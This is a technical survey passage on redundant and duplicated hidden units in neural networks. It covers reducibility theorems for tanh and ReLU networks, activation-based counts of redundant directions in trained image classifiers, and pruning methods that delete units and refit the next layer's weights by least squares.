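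It is easy to forget the bias when comparing units by their weights. ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) have the same incoming weight, but the second stays at zero until x reaches 1. Researchers often compare units by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point the same way. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), which covers how units gather into groups during training, notes that two ReLU units with a cosine similarity of 1 can act as one. This is right if the biases are zero, or if each list includes the bias as an extra weight.

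For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that there is very little else to look for. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, builds on this result. A network is reducible if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. A unit's outgoing weights are all zero.
2. A unit's incoming weights are all zero, so its activation is constant.
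3. Two units have the same incoming weights and bias.
4. Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

Sussmann showed that a smaller network can compute exactly the same function if and only if the original is reducible. So tanh units can't have an exact dependency in which three or more units are all needed and none is constant. If they did, you could delete one unit and adjust the others to keep the function the same, even though the network met none of the four conditions for reducibility.

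Each condition also comes with a way to remove a unit. In the first case, you delete it. In the second, you delete it and add its constant contribution to the next layer's biases. In the third, you merge the two units and add their outgoing weights together.

In the fourth, you subtract one outgoing weight from the other instead. If the second of two ReLU units has λ times the weights and bias of the first, the merged outgoing weight is a₁ + λa₂ (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*).

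Here is a network with one input and four tanh units, the last of which has an incoming weight of zero:

f(x) = 2·tanh(3x + 1) + 3·tanh(3x + 1) + 5·tanh(−3x − 1) + 4·tanh(0.5)

The first two units merge into one with an outgoing weight of 5. The third is its opposite, so merging again gives an outgoing weight of 5 − 5 = 0, and the merged unit can be removed. The fourth contributes a constant 1.85, which the output bias can absorb. The network therefore needs no hidden units. Its centred activation matrix still has rank 1, because the first three units share a pattern that varies with the input. Farrugia-Roberts calls the smallest sufficient number of units the rank of the network. This differs from the rank of H because it depends on the outgoing weights, which H does not contain.

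Farrugia-Roberts (2023) points out in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* that the number of inputs does not limit this kind of rank, although it would in a linear network. The units tanh(x), tanh(x + 1), tanh(x + 2) and so on are linearly independent, however many there are, even though their centred pre-activations are identical.

Copies also make it harder to say which unit computes a feature. Suppose a spare unit has outgoing weights of zero. Without changing the network's function, you can gradually change the spare unit's incoming weights to match those of a working unit, then gradually transfer the working unit's outgoing weights to it. Farrugia-Roberts uses moves like this to show that a continuous path connects any two sets of weights that give a reducible network the same function. If the network has at least twice as many units as it needs, a path of seven straight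 segments is enough.

Almost no networks meet these conditions exactly. Training may still favor the ones that do, since it doesn't choose weights at random, but in practice you would expect to find near-copies. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines a second count, the smallest number of units a network would need if you could first change every weight and bias by up to ε. Exact copies are easy to count by sorting the units, but deciding whether this second count is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

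The hard part is choosing the groups. For example, three units might have the same bias and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with ε = 0.1. A simple method starts a group at 1.0, adds 1.1, and then has to start a second group for 1.2. But all three weights could move to 1.1, so one group is enough.

### Dependencies without copies

ReLU units can be exactly dependent even when no two of them are copies. The reason is that

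ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

for every z. Two opposite ReLU units can therefore reproduce their pre-activation exactly, and pre-activations add up in ways that activations usually don't. Take three such pairs, for z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂. The first two differences add up to the third, so

ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(−z₂) − ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) = 0

For example, when z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −3, the sum is 2 − 0 + 0 − 3 − 0 + 1 = 0. If z₁ and z₂ can vary independently, this is the only linear relation between the six units, and no two of them are proportional. A varied dataset therefore gives an activation matrix of rank 5. You could delete any one of the six units and recover the same function by adjusting the outgoing weights of the other five.

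Ramakrishnan proves that, for a single hidden layer of ReLU units, every exact relation comes either from the simple cases (constant units, unused units and copies) or from this identity. One of the examples is a pair of three-unit networks:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

They compute the same function, although no unit in the first is a copy of any unit in the second.

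This choice matters for a claim by Orhan and Pitkow (2017) in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*. They studied why training slows down near settings of the weights where some weights can change without affecting the network's function. They listed three such settings: a unit stops contributing, two units become identical, or several units become linearly dependent. They wrote that the third can arise exactly only if the network is linear.

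For one hidden layer of tanh units, Sussmann's theorem supports them. For ReLU, the six units above are a counterexample. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1) to their outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function, which is the situation Orhan and Pitkow describe. Their own experiments used ReLU networks. The same relation holds for GELU, SiLU and softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), because each satisfies f(z) − f(−z) = z.

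There are other counterexamples. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give one with only three units. Their nonlinearity is a ReLU that stops rising at 1, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), and it satisfies

ρ(t) − ½·ρ(2t) − ½·ρ(2t − 1) = 0

With ordinary ReLU, four units can be enough if you centre the activations. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use the identity

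ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(−2x + 1) − ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) = −1

Some ways of rewriting a ReLU network without changing the function it computes involve several layers at once. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) uses two hidden layers to compute the same function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which uses one.

Exact relations among opposite pairs are probably uncommon in trained networks. They require several pairs of units with exactly opposite weights and biases, and the pre-activations must also be dependent across pairs. With 768 inputs and random directions, this would take at least 769 pairs. So the claim that exact dependencies occur only in linear networks is wrong, but it may be a reasonable guide in practice.

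Orhan and Pitkow also expected approximate dependencies to affect nonlinear networks, and found some evidence for this. They trained 100 ReLU networks, each with 30 hidden layers of 128 units, and compared the ten that learned best with the ten that learned worst. In the worst ten, the three strongest directions in each layer explained more of the variance in its activations, and the units' incoming weights were more similar. This is only a correlation, however. The share of variance in three directions measures how concentrated a layer's activity is, but doesn't show whether any unit is nearly redundant.

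### Why weights and activations disagree on real data

Weight comparisons treat every direction of the input as equally important, while real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If C is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, the covariance between the pre-activations of units i and j is

wᵢᵀ C wⱼ

The correlation between two units' pre-activations is guaranteed to equal the cosine similarity of their weights only when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose one unit takes its value from a single pixel and another from the pixel next to it. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but if the two pixels have a correlation of 0.95, so do the pre-activations. Units with similar weights can also have weakly correlated pre-activations. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.93, but if the second input is uncorrelated with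 the first and has ten times its standard deviation, the correlation between the pre-activations is only 0.24.

Deeper layers have a further problem, because their inputs are the activations of other units. If an early layer has two copies of the same unit, one unit in the next layer could use the first copy and another could use the second. These two later units would have weights at right angles but identical activations. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) lists a more general version of this among the reasons different weights can give the same function: a layer's inputs may lie in a flat region with fewer dimensions than the layer has inputs. Differences between weights in directions outside that region don't affect what the units compute.

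Even when the inputs vary equally in every direction, ReLU changes how similar two units are. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution and units with zero bias, the values are:

| Cosine of the weights | Cosine of the ReLU activations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0 |

The second column is the cosine similarity between two columns of H. When two units have very similar weights, their activations are about equally similar, so comparing weights is a reasonable way to look for near-copies under these conditions. Units with opposite weights have activations with zero cosine similarity under ReLU, while under tanh one unit's activations are a copy of the other's with the sign flipped.

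### What weight-based counts have found

RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller made an early count of duplicate units in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained fully connected networks with first layers of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They linked any two units whose incoming weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and counted each set of linked units as one group. A layer of 100 units had 91 groups, and a layer of 500 had 277. Doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 added only 79 groups, for a total of 356.

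Dropout made little difference to the repeats, although switching off random units during training might be expected to discourage them. With 80% dropout, the two larger layers still had only 285 and 384 groups. The groups in the 500-unit layer also changed during training, as many units became similar around the first sharp fall in training error and then gradually grew more distinct.

These numbers probably don't exactly match the number of different features. A cosine of 0.9 allows an angle of about 26 degrees, and linking lets groups form chains. If A is 26 degrees from B and B is 26 degrees from C, A and C can have a cosine of only 0.62 and still end up in the same group. On the other hand, neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so weights that look different may respond to photographs in much the same way. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that the weights looked noisy when they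 trained with little weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Such fine-grained noise lowers the cosine similarity but may have little effect on a unit's response to a natural image.

To merge a group, they first scaled each unit's incoming weights to length 1 and multiplied its outgoing weights by the original length. They then replaced the group with a single unit that had the average of the incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. In the fully connected networks, merging lost less accuracy than deleting the same number of units with small weights. In the convolutional networks, near-copies were uncommon in the first layer and absent from the later one, and deleting units with small weights worked as well as merging or better.

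RoyChowdhury and colleagues also remark that copies lower the rank of the weight matrix, but a low rank doesn't imply copies. Units A, C and D from the first example have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These three vectors have rank 2, but D's activation equals the sum of A's and C's only on some inputs.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary choose which units to delete by examining the weights and biases. They add the biases to the weight matrix as an extra row, apply pivoted QR, and delete the units whose columns are nearly linearly dependent, without adjusting the remaining weights. In one test, a network with 12 hidden layers of 600 units classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Deleting 27 of the 7,200 units lowered the accuracy to 98.16%, and deleting 998 lowered it to 63.37%. Retraining the network after deleting the 998 units raised its accuracy to 98.39%.

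A test on census data gave a similar result. Deleting 77 units from a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year reduced its accuracy from 86.05% to 76.38%, the same as always predicting the lower income. Retraining brought it back to 86.03%. These networks had more units than they needed, but the remaining units did not make up for the deleted ones without retraining, so the dependencies in the weights are poor evidence of repeated features.

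In *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019) studied what makes similar weights more common. They repeatedly merged groups of units whose average cosine similarity was above a threshold. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the number of surplus units grew almost in proportion to layer width and also increased with depth. No pair of units had a similarity above 0.4 in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, but many pairs had a similarity of around 0.9 in a network with four such layers.

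They also found more surplus units with the logistic function than with tanh or ReLU.

This comparison may be unfair, because tanh and the logistic function allow copies with opposite weights, and a method that looks only for high positive similarity misses them. Some of the thresholds were as low as 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees, and weights that far apart are not close to being copies for any of these nonlinearities. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the share of surplus channels rose noticeably once the networks had 13 convolutional layers.

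In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) suggest that convolutional networks can develop many near-copies under the right conditions. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with GELU to avoid complications from rescaled copies. They counted two units as identical only if both their incoming and outgoing weights matched to within about 10% of their length. For vectors of equal length, this means a cosine of at least about 0.995, so the test is much stricter than the 2017 one.

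Several layers still had large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. The proposed explanation is that the randomness of training can make similar units converge, and once two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same updates and stay identical. The difference from the 2017 result may come from the deeper networks, the longer training or the learning rate.

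Weight-based counts of copied units within a layer are harder to find for large language models. *DOCS* (2025) compares the weights of whole layers and finds that neighboring layers are more alike than distant ones, but this doesn't show how many units within a layer are copies. Many recent language models use gated units, which apply a nonlinearity to one weighted sum and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) finds that most of these units respond to two different input directions. A weight check has to compare both directions, since two units can share one and still compute different things.

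### Using the weights to check a match

To find repeated features, it makes most sense to start with the activations and then examine the weights of the units that the SVD and pivoted QR pick out. Suppose two ReLU units have activations in the ratio λ on every recorded input. If the second unit's weights and bias are also λ times the first's, the units are exact duplicates up to scale, and the ratio will hold on any new input.

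If the weights don't match, one can calculate the leftover pre-activation, z₂ − λz₁, on each input. If it is zero on every input, the units differ only in directions in which the layer's inputs don't vary. The match will hold on any dataset if the inputs come from an earlier layer that can never produce such variation, but if they are photographs that all happen to have a black border, the units may not match on other photographs.

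When the leftover is nonzero on some inputs, the activations match only because both units are inactive on those inputs, as in the earlier example with x₁ and x₁ + x₂. A new input can break such a match. In that example, the input (1, 1) gives activations of 1 and 2, so adding its row to H would show that the two units are different.

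## How much redundancy has been found in trained networks?

Most published measurements on activations count the directions that account for most of a layer's activity and treat the rest of its width as redundant, without matching up individual units. If a layer of 500 units varies mainly along 60 directions, the other 440 dimensions count as redundant. The layer may still contain no copied units, because 500 different mixtures of 60 patterns would give the same count.

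### The first counts

In 1991, Andreas Weigend and David Rumelhart tracked a count of this kind during training, using the rank of the covariance matrix of the units' activations. Levin, Leen and Moody note in *Fast Pruning Using Principal Components* that Weigend and Rumelhart called it the "effective dimension of hidden units" and discussed it in connection with early stopping, or ending training before the network fits the noise in its examples. According to Santos and colleagues, Weigend and Rumelhart also calculated the effective rank of the layer's weights. The two ranks became equal as the network converged, which they took as a sign that training could end.

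Caruana, Lawrence and Giles report in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* that Weigend later found networks learn a problem's eigenvectors in sequence, starting with the first. Their own experiment is consistent with this. They trained a network with 800 hidden units to pronounce English text and repeatedly compared its outputs with those of the best networks of 10 to 400 units. Its outputs were most similar first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network. So a large network can behave like a small one early in training. The outputs don't show what the other units are doing, though. Those units could be copies, nearly silent, or cancelling each other out.

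Santos and colleagues tested whether a network whose activations have few significant directions could be replaced by a smaller one. They trained tanh networks on five small datasets and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values. They counted 3 directions for a layer of 10 units, 4 for 24 units, 4 for 50, 8 for 28 and 3 for 30. They then trained new networks with one hidden unit per direction. Test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on two datasets and rose on the other three, by four points in one case.

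That is good evidence that the tasks needed few units, but not that the original units were copies. On the breast cancer data, a perceptron with no hidden layer reached 97.8%, while the 50-unit network reached 95.4%, so this task required fewer than four directions.

### What happens as networks get wider

Making a network wider usually doesn't reduce its accuracy on new data, even when it already has far more parameters than training examples. To find out what the extra units were doing, Casper and colleagues trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width, and recorded each layer's activations on the test set. They counted a layer's redundant units as its width minus the number of principal components needed to explain at least 95% of the variance in its activations. Lowering this threshold to as little as 85% gave similar trends.

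Their main statistic is the gain, the average factor by which the number of redundant units grows when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that the number of redundant units grows in proportion to the width, as they expect in networks with random, untrained weights. Suppose a layer of 100 units needs 40 independent directions, and a layer of 200 needs 60. The number of redundant units rises from 60 to 140, a gain of 2.33. A gain above 2 doesn't mean that all the new units are redundant, since the wider layer in this example also has 20 more independent directions.

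| Networks | Gain in redundant units per doubling |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| Separate parts of ResNet18 on ImageNet | 1.92 to 2.37 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, with true or random labels | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| AlexNet with five choices of regularization | 2.17 to 2.39 |
| AlexNet with three initializations | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Small fully connected networks on synthetic data | 2.08 to 2.45 |

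The first column lists well-known image networks. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only Inception-v3's redundancy grew more slowly than its width. Its test was also the least complete, because Casper and colleagues couldn't train it at two or four times its normal width on their hardware and widened a single layer for those sizes.

These modest gains compound as the width keeps doubling. At the highest value, 2.59, four doublings would multiply the number of redundant units by about 45 and the width by 16, so the redundant share of the network would nearly triple. Depth had no consistent effect on the number of redundant units in a layer.

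The random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that redundancy appears because a network has found a simple rule and doesn't need its remaining units. When the labels on the training images are random, there is no rule to find, so the network can only memorize them. Networks of normal width or more still fitted at least 99% of these labels, and their redundant units more than doubled with each doubling of width. Growing redundancy therefore doesn't show that a network will do well on new images.

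Explicit regularization had little effect on the trends. Casper and colleagues tried random changes to the training images, dropout and weight decay, each alone and all three together, and also trained without any of them. Changing the optimizer, learning rate, batch size or length of training also made little difference. Correlations between neighboring pixels do not fully explain the redundancy, because the gains were still above 2 on the synthetic data. Those data were uncorrelated random numbers, 10 or 10,000 per example, labeled by a small random network.

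The initialization method mattered more, shifting the balance between redundant units and prunable ones. The three methods draw the starting weights from normal distributions with different variances. With the low-variance Glorot method, the pairwise correlations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer increased only slightly as the network got wider, and more of the extra width went into prunable units. The correlations increased much more with the higher-variance He method.

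These correlations are the only part of the study that is relevant to copied features. The gains are counts of missing dimensions, and the 5% tolerance probably makes them too high, because strong copies of one feature can push weaker features into the last 5%.

Casper and colleagues also asked whether redundant units make wide networks harder to interpret. They generated images that strongly activate individual units in narrow and wide versions of ResNet18 and Inception-v3. They then measured how much neighboring pixels differed, treating smoother images as easier to interpret. Width affected smoothness in various layers, but narrow networks did not consistently produce smoother images. This is weak evidence either way, since a smooth image can still be meaningless.

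### Groups of units that repeat each other

Doimo and colleagues came closer to looking for copies. They picked units at random from the last hidden layer of a trained network, silenced the rest of that layer, and measured the test error without retraining. They did this 500 times for each number of units kept. One network classified handwritten digits as odd or even and had 512 units in this layer. The others were wide residual networks, with 512 units for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for its 100-class version, CIFAR-100.

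Small groups of units did badly. Above a critical size, a random group did about as well as a complete network whose last layer had only that many units, and it classified almost all the training images correctly. The critical size was about 50 units for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The digit network therefore has enough units for about ten such groups, and each of the other two has enough for about five.

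Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones. Each group as a whole is a copy of the others, but a unit needn't resemble any other unit, whether in its own group or another. If each unit is a random mixture of 20 equally strong features, two units typically have a correlation of only about 0.2, positive or negative. A pairwise search for near-duplicate units would therefore find almost nothing, even though any large enough group carries all 20 features.

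They also used linear regression to predict the whole layer's activations from one group. With enough units, the predictions explained nearly all the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated from unit to unit. The good predictions are what you would expect from any layer with few strong directions. The uncorrelated errors are more informative. If a group lacked a real feature, the predictions for all the units that use this feature would go wrong on the same images. Errors with no such pattern look more like separate noise in each unit. (The noise here is a fixed departure from the shared features that differs from unit to unit.)

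Copies like these can improve accuracy by averaging out the noise. Suppose n groups each provide the correct value plus an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two groups have correlation ρ. The average of the groups then has an error with standard deviation

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the error of the average is s/√n, so quadrupling the number of groups halves it. If the groups are exact copies, ρ is 1 and the error stays at s however many there are. Averaging therefore helps only when the repeats differ at least slightly.

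The gap between a network's test error and that of an ensemble of 20 networks also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√W, where W is the layer's width. This wouldn't establish averaging on its own, and it is weaker evidence than the regression errors, because other measures of error can shrink at a different rate under the same averaging. A squared error, for example, would fall as 1/n. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the error on the digit task fell as 1/W without weight decay.

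A strict rank threshold would miss this redundancy entirely. Suppose a layer has 512 units, each with a standard deviation of 1, recorded on 10,000 images. The units are mixtures of 20 equally strong features, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each. The first 20 singular values are then about 500, and the noise spreads the other 492 between about 7.7 and 12.3. None is anywhere near zero:

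| Threshold | Directions counted | Redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy's rounding-error default | 512 | 0 |
| 1% of the largest singular value | 512 | 0 |
| 5% of the largest singular value | 20 | 492 |
| 95% of the variance | 20 | 492 |

No unit is an exact combination of the others, but 20 directions account for 99% of the variance.

According to Doimo and colleagues, clones appear only if training includes regularization and continues until the training error is zero. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the regression errors became less correlated until about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, large random groups of neurons also reached zero training error, and the test error improved a little more. Without weight decay, the regression errors stayed correlated throughout. Widening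 only the last layer of a network that was otherwise too narrow didn't produce clones either.

The main negative result comes from ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues widened ResNet50 until its last hidden layer had 8,192 units, four times the usual number, but it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Even 4,096 of the units reconstructed the rest less accurately than in the smaller tasks, and the reconstruction errors stayed correlated. Casper and colleagues found growing redundancy in ResNet18 on ImageNet, but they averaged over all layers and ignored 5% of the variance. A layer can have many directions with little variance without containing several complete copies of its representation.

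### How full is a layer?

*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (Richter, Shenk and colleagues, 2021) defines a layer's saturation as the number of directions needed to explain a chosen share of the variance, divided by the number of units. A saturation of 0.25 means that a quarter of the layer's dimensions are enough to explain that share. Researchers can track saturation while a network trains by building up the covariance matrix one batch at a time.

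They chose how much variance to keep by testing the effect on accuracy. After training, they projected the activations of every hidden layer onto its strongest directions, discarding everything else, and compared the network's accuracy with and without this step. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference over 26 trained networks when they kept 99.6% of the variance. Keeping 99.9% improved accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, so some of the discarded variation was slightly harmful. Keeping 99% lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Ignoring 5% therefore seems like too much, although the losses from projecting every layer at once may add up.

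In the deeper VGG19, 99.95% of the variance was enough. Capturing it took an average of 1,841 of the 5,860 directions in all layers combined, or about 31%. The average saturation per layer was higher, at 47%, so the wider layers had a disproportionate share of the unused dimensions. These large savings again come from unused dimensions rather than repeated features.

Richter and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The third column below applies the average saturation to a layer that has 512 channels at full width:

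| Width | Average saturation | Directions used in such a layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 0.473 | 30 of 64 | 77.2% |
| Half | 0.207 | 53 of 256 | 81.5% |
| Full | 0.121 | 62 of 512 | 79.8% |

Going from half to full width adds 256 channels but only about nine directions. The number of unused dimensions rises from 203 to 450, a factor of 2.2, which is close to the gains Casper and colleagues found. This agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different data and chose their thresholds differently.

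Saturation also depends on image size. On CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 by 32 pixels, ResNet18 had high saturation in its early layers and low saturation in its later ones. Enlarging the images to 1,024 by 1,024 reversed the pattern. Saturation was most even at 224 by 224, the size ResNet18 was designed for. Accuracy was also highest at that size, at 92.6%, compared with 84.6% at 32 by 32 and 86.8% at 1,024 by 1,024.

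Richter and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to see what the low-saturation layers contributed. The classifiers hardly improved from one low-saturation layer to the next. Removing such layers from VGG19 and retraining the rest cut the number of parameters from 20.2 million to 2.4 million and raised accuracy from 86.6% to 89.4%. These layers were probably mostly passing on an answer that earlier layers had already computed, and ten classes don't require many directions. A low count of directions in one layer can therefore be a sign of unnecessary depth, even when no features are repeated within that layer.

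### Later measurements

These experiments used small networks and image classifiers, so their percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for current language models. More recent papers report related counts, but the quantities differ in ways that matter for finding repeated features.

Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, found that the local rank of fully connected networks falls during the final phase of training. Local rank measures the dimension of the surface on which a layer's activations lie. This result is compatible with Weigend's finding that networks add directions one at a time, which describes a different stage and a different quantity. A falling local rank doesn't guarantee any new null vectors, because a curved surface can have a low dimension and still extend in many directions. For example, the points (cos t, sin t) lie on a one-dimensional curve, but the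 two columns are linearly independent. The networks that Doimo and colleagues studied show the same gap. Their activations had intrinsic dimensions of about 2, 12 and 14 on the three tasks, while predictions of the full layer kept improving steadily up to about 6, 20 and 60 units.

*Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) applies the participation ratio to the 512 recurrent units of a network that controls simulated fish. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets containing 5% to 100% of the units, with 30 draws per size. This is a useful check because a difference between two conditions that disappears when the number of units changes may come from the sample size rather than the network's activity.

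*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) counts the active units in a small network from its weights alone. It multiplies the size of each unit's incoming weight by the size of its outgoing weight, then takes the participation ratio of these products. Two exact copies with equal weights count as two active units, so the count falls when units become inactive but not when they become identical.

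## Can the flagged units be removed without changing what the network does?

If a layer's activations vary along only 60 directions, a narrower layer should be able to replace it. Deleting the flagged units and checking whether the outputs change is a practical test, but not a fair one on its own, because the next layer may still use a unit that is an exact copy of another.

### Redundant units and prunable units

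Casper and colleagues show with a simple construction that a unit can be redundant, prunable, both or neither. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and outgoing weights θ, so its output is θu. They then double the width of the layer without changing the output:

| Activations | Outgoing weights | Is the second half redundant? | Is it prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
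| u, u | θ, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| u, v (v unrelated to u) | θ, 0 | No | Yes |
| u, u | ½(θ + b), ½(θ − b) | Yes | Not if b is large |

In the last row, the two contributions add up to θu whatever b is. With θ = 1 and b = 99, the outgoing weights are 50 and −49, and the output is 50u − 49u = u. Deleting the second copy changes the output to 50u, and deleting the first changes it to −49u. The SVD of the activations is the same for this layer as for the one in the first row, because only the outgoing weights differ.

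Weights like 50 and −49 are probably rare in networks trained with weight decay. Their squares sum to 4,901, compared with 0.5 for two weights of 0.5, so the penalty pushes copies towards equal weights. Even then, it may not be possible to prune a copy, because deleting it halves the feature's contribution.

Deleting several units together can also have a different effect from deleting each one alone. If two copies have outgoing weights of 50 and −50, their contributions cancel, so you can delete both without changing what the network does, but deleting only one would severely disrupt it.

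Casper and colleagues measured prunability in trained networks by deleting random units until 20% of the test images received a different label. In ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86, while the number of redundant units roughly doubled. This suggests that the two measures capture different properties. The comparison is slightly inexact because the deletion test counted every grid position of a convolutional channel as a separate unit.

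### Repairing the next layer

To delete a redundant unit safely, you have to adjust the weights of the next layer. Let H_K contain the columns of H for the units to keep and H_R the columns for the units to remove, and let W_K and W_R be their outgoing weights. Apart from its biases, the next layer's pre-activations are

H_K W_K + H_R W_R

Now find the matrix L for which H_K L is as close as possible to H_R, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors. If the kept columns are linearly independent, the answer is

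L = (H_Kᵀ H_K)⁻¹ H_Kᵀ H_R

Replacing H_R with H_K L gives

H_K W_K + H_R W_R ≈ H_K (W_K + L W_R)

You can delete the flagged units and change the outgoing weights of the others from W_K to W_K + L W_R. If the dependency is exact, every later layer gets the same pre-activations as before on the recorded inputs. For the two copies of u, L is 1, so the new weight is 50 + 1 · (−49) = 1. Merging units with identical incoming weights is a special case of this method.

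Here is the repair applied to the four units from the first example, where B = 2A and D = A + C on the original inputs. Suppose the next layer computes

3A + B − 2C + 4D

Keeping only A and C gives 3A + 2A − 2C + 4(A + C) = 9A + 2C. On the input (2, 1), the full layer and the repaired layer both give 20. On the input (1, −3), which was not in the original table, the full layer gives 5 and the repaired layer gives 9. The whole error comes from D, which equals A + C only on some inputs. B is an exact duplicate, so removing it is safe on every input.

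You can also add a column of ones to H_K so that the fit can include a constant. The coefficients for that column go into the next layer's biases. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses only this part of the repair, replacing each removed unit with its average activation. This is reasonable for units that hardly vary, but it would lose most of what a strongly varying copy contributes.

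Another approach is to fit the next layer's pre-activations directly, as Casper and colleagues do in an appendix. For a given set of kept units, this gives the same new weights. *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) also uses the pre-activations to choose which units to keep. The advantage over using H alone is that units with tiny outgoing weights don't need to be reconstructed accurately.

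Large outgoing weights cause the opposite problem. Suppose the second copy of u is u + e, where e is a small difference unrelated to u. The original output is 50u − 49(u + e) = u − 49e, while the repaired output is about u. If e is 1% of the size of u, the error is about half the size of u. A threshold on the singular values therefore can't guarantee a small change in the output unless the outgoing weights are also small.

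The repair uses pivoted QR, or another method that selects existing units, because the SVD doesn't identify units to keep. Each singular direction is a weighted sum of activations, and usually no incoming weights would make a single unit compute that sum, so getting 60 singular directions from a layer of 500 units would still require running all the units involved. Deleting whole units avoids this problem because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

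*Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) uses a different method for units with the logistic (sigmoid) function. This function is invertible, so the method can convert activations back into pre-activations and fit those by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. It would not work directly with ReLU, because an activation of zero could have come from any negative pre-activation.

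*GRAIL* (2026) points out that pruning methods often leave the next layer uncorrected and rely on retraining to recover the lost accuracy. Retraining is fine for compression, but it weakens the test of redundancy because it can rebuild a feature that the deletion destroyed. This may have happened in the digit network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary pruned.

### Early methods

Psichogios and Ungar (1994), in *SVD-NET*, made the SVD part of training. Abid, Fnaiech and Najim, in *A New Neural Network Pruning Method Based on the Singular Value Decomposition*, describe and extend this approach, which alternates between two steps. The algorithm adjusts the incoming weights by nonlinear optimization while holding the outgoing weights fixed, then records the hidden activations and uses the SVD to calculate new outgoing weights by least squares. Small singular values in the second step indicate redundant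 units, which the algorithm removes before training continues.

The least-squares step works much like the repair above, but it fits the correct answer for each training example instead of the original network's output. The smaller network may therefore perform well without reproducing the original's outputs. Psichogios and Ungar demonstrated the method by modeling a chemical reactor.

Their version had linear output units, and Abid and colleagues extended it to sigmoid ones. Abid's group reduced the hidden units from 15 to 11 on a problem based on the sine function, and from 38 to 29 on recognizing small pixel patterns. The number of redundant units depended on the initial weights, and the group looked for a range of initial weights that produced as many as possible, so their figures are closer to a best case than to a typical amount of redundancy.

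In 2010, Santos and colleagues proposed counting directions in the training errors instead of in the activations. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating weight updates, gives each hidden unit an error signal on each example. They arranged these signals in a matrix, applied the SVD or principal component analysis, and used the 95% rule to choose the number of hidden units. They did the same with the local gradients, which are the error signals multiplied by the slope of each unit's nonlinearity.

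The error signals suggested one hidden unit for the three datasets with two outputs, and two for the two datasets with three outputs. Such small numbers are expected because each hidden unit's error signal is a weighted sum of the signals at the outputs, so the rank of the error-signal matrix can't exceed the number of outputs, however many different features the hidden layer computes. On an artificial dataset that no straight line could separate, the suggested network with one hidden unit got about 67% of the test examples right, compared with 99.6% for the original network with ten.

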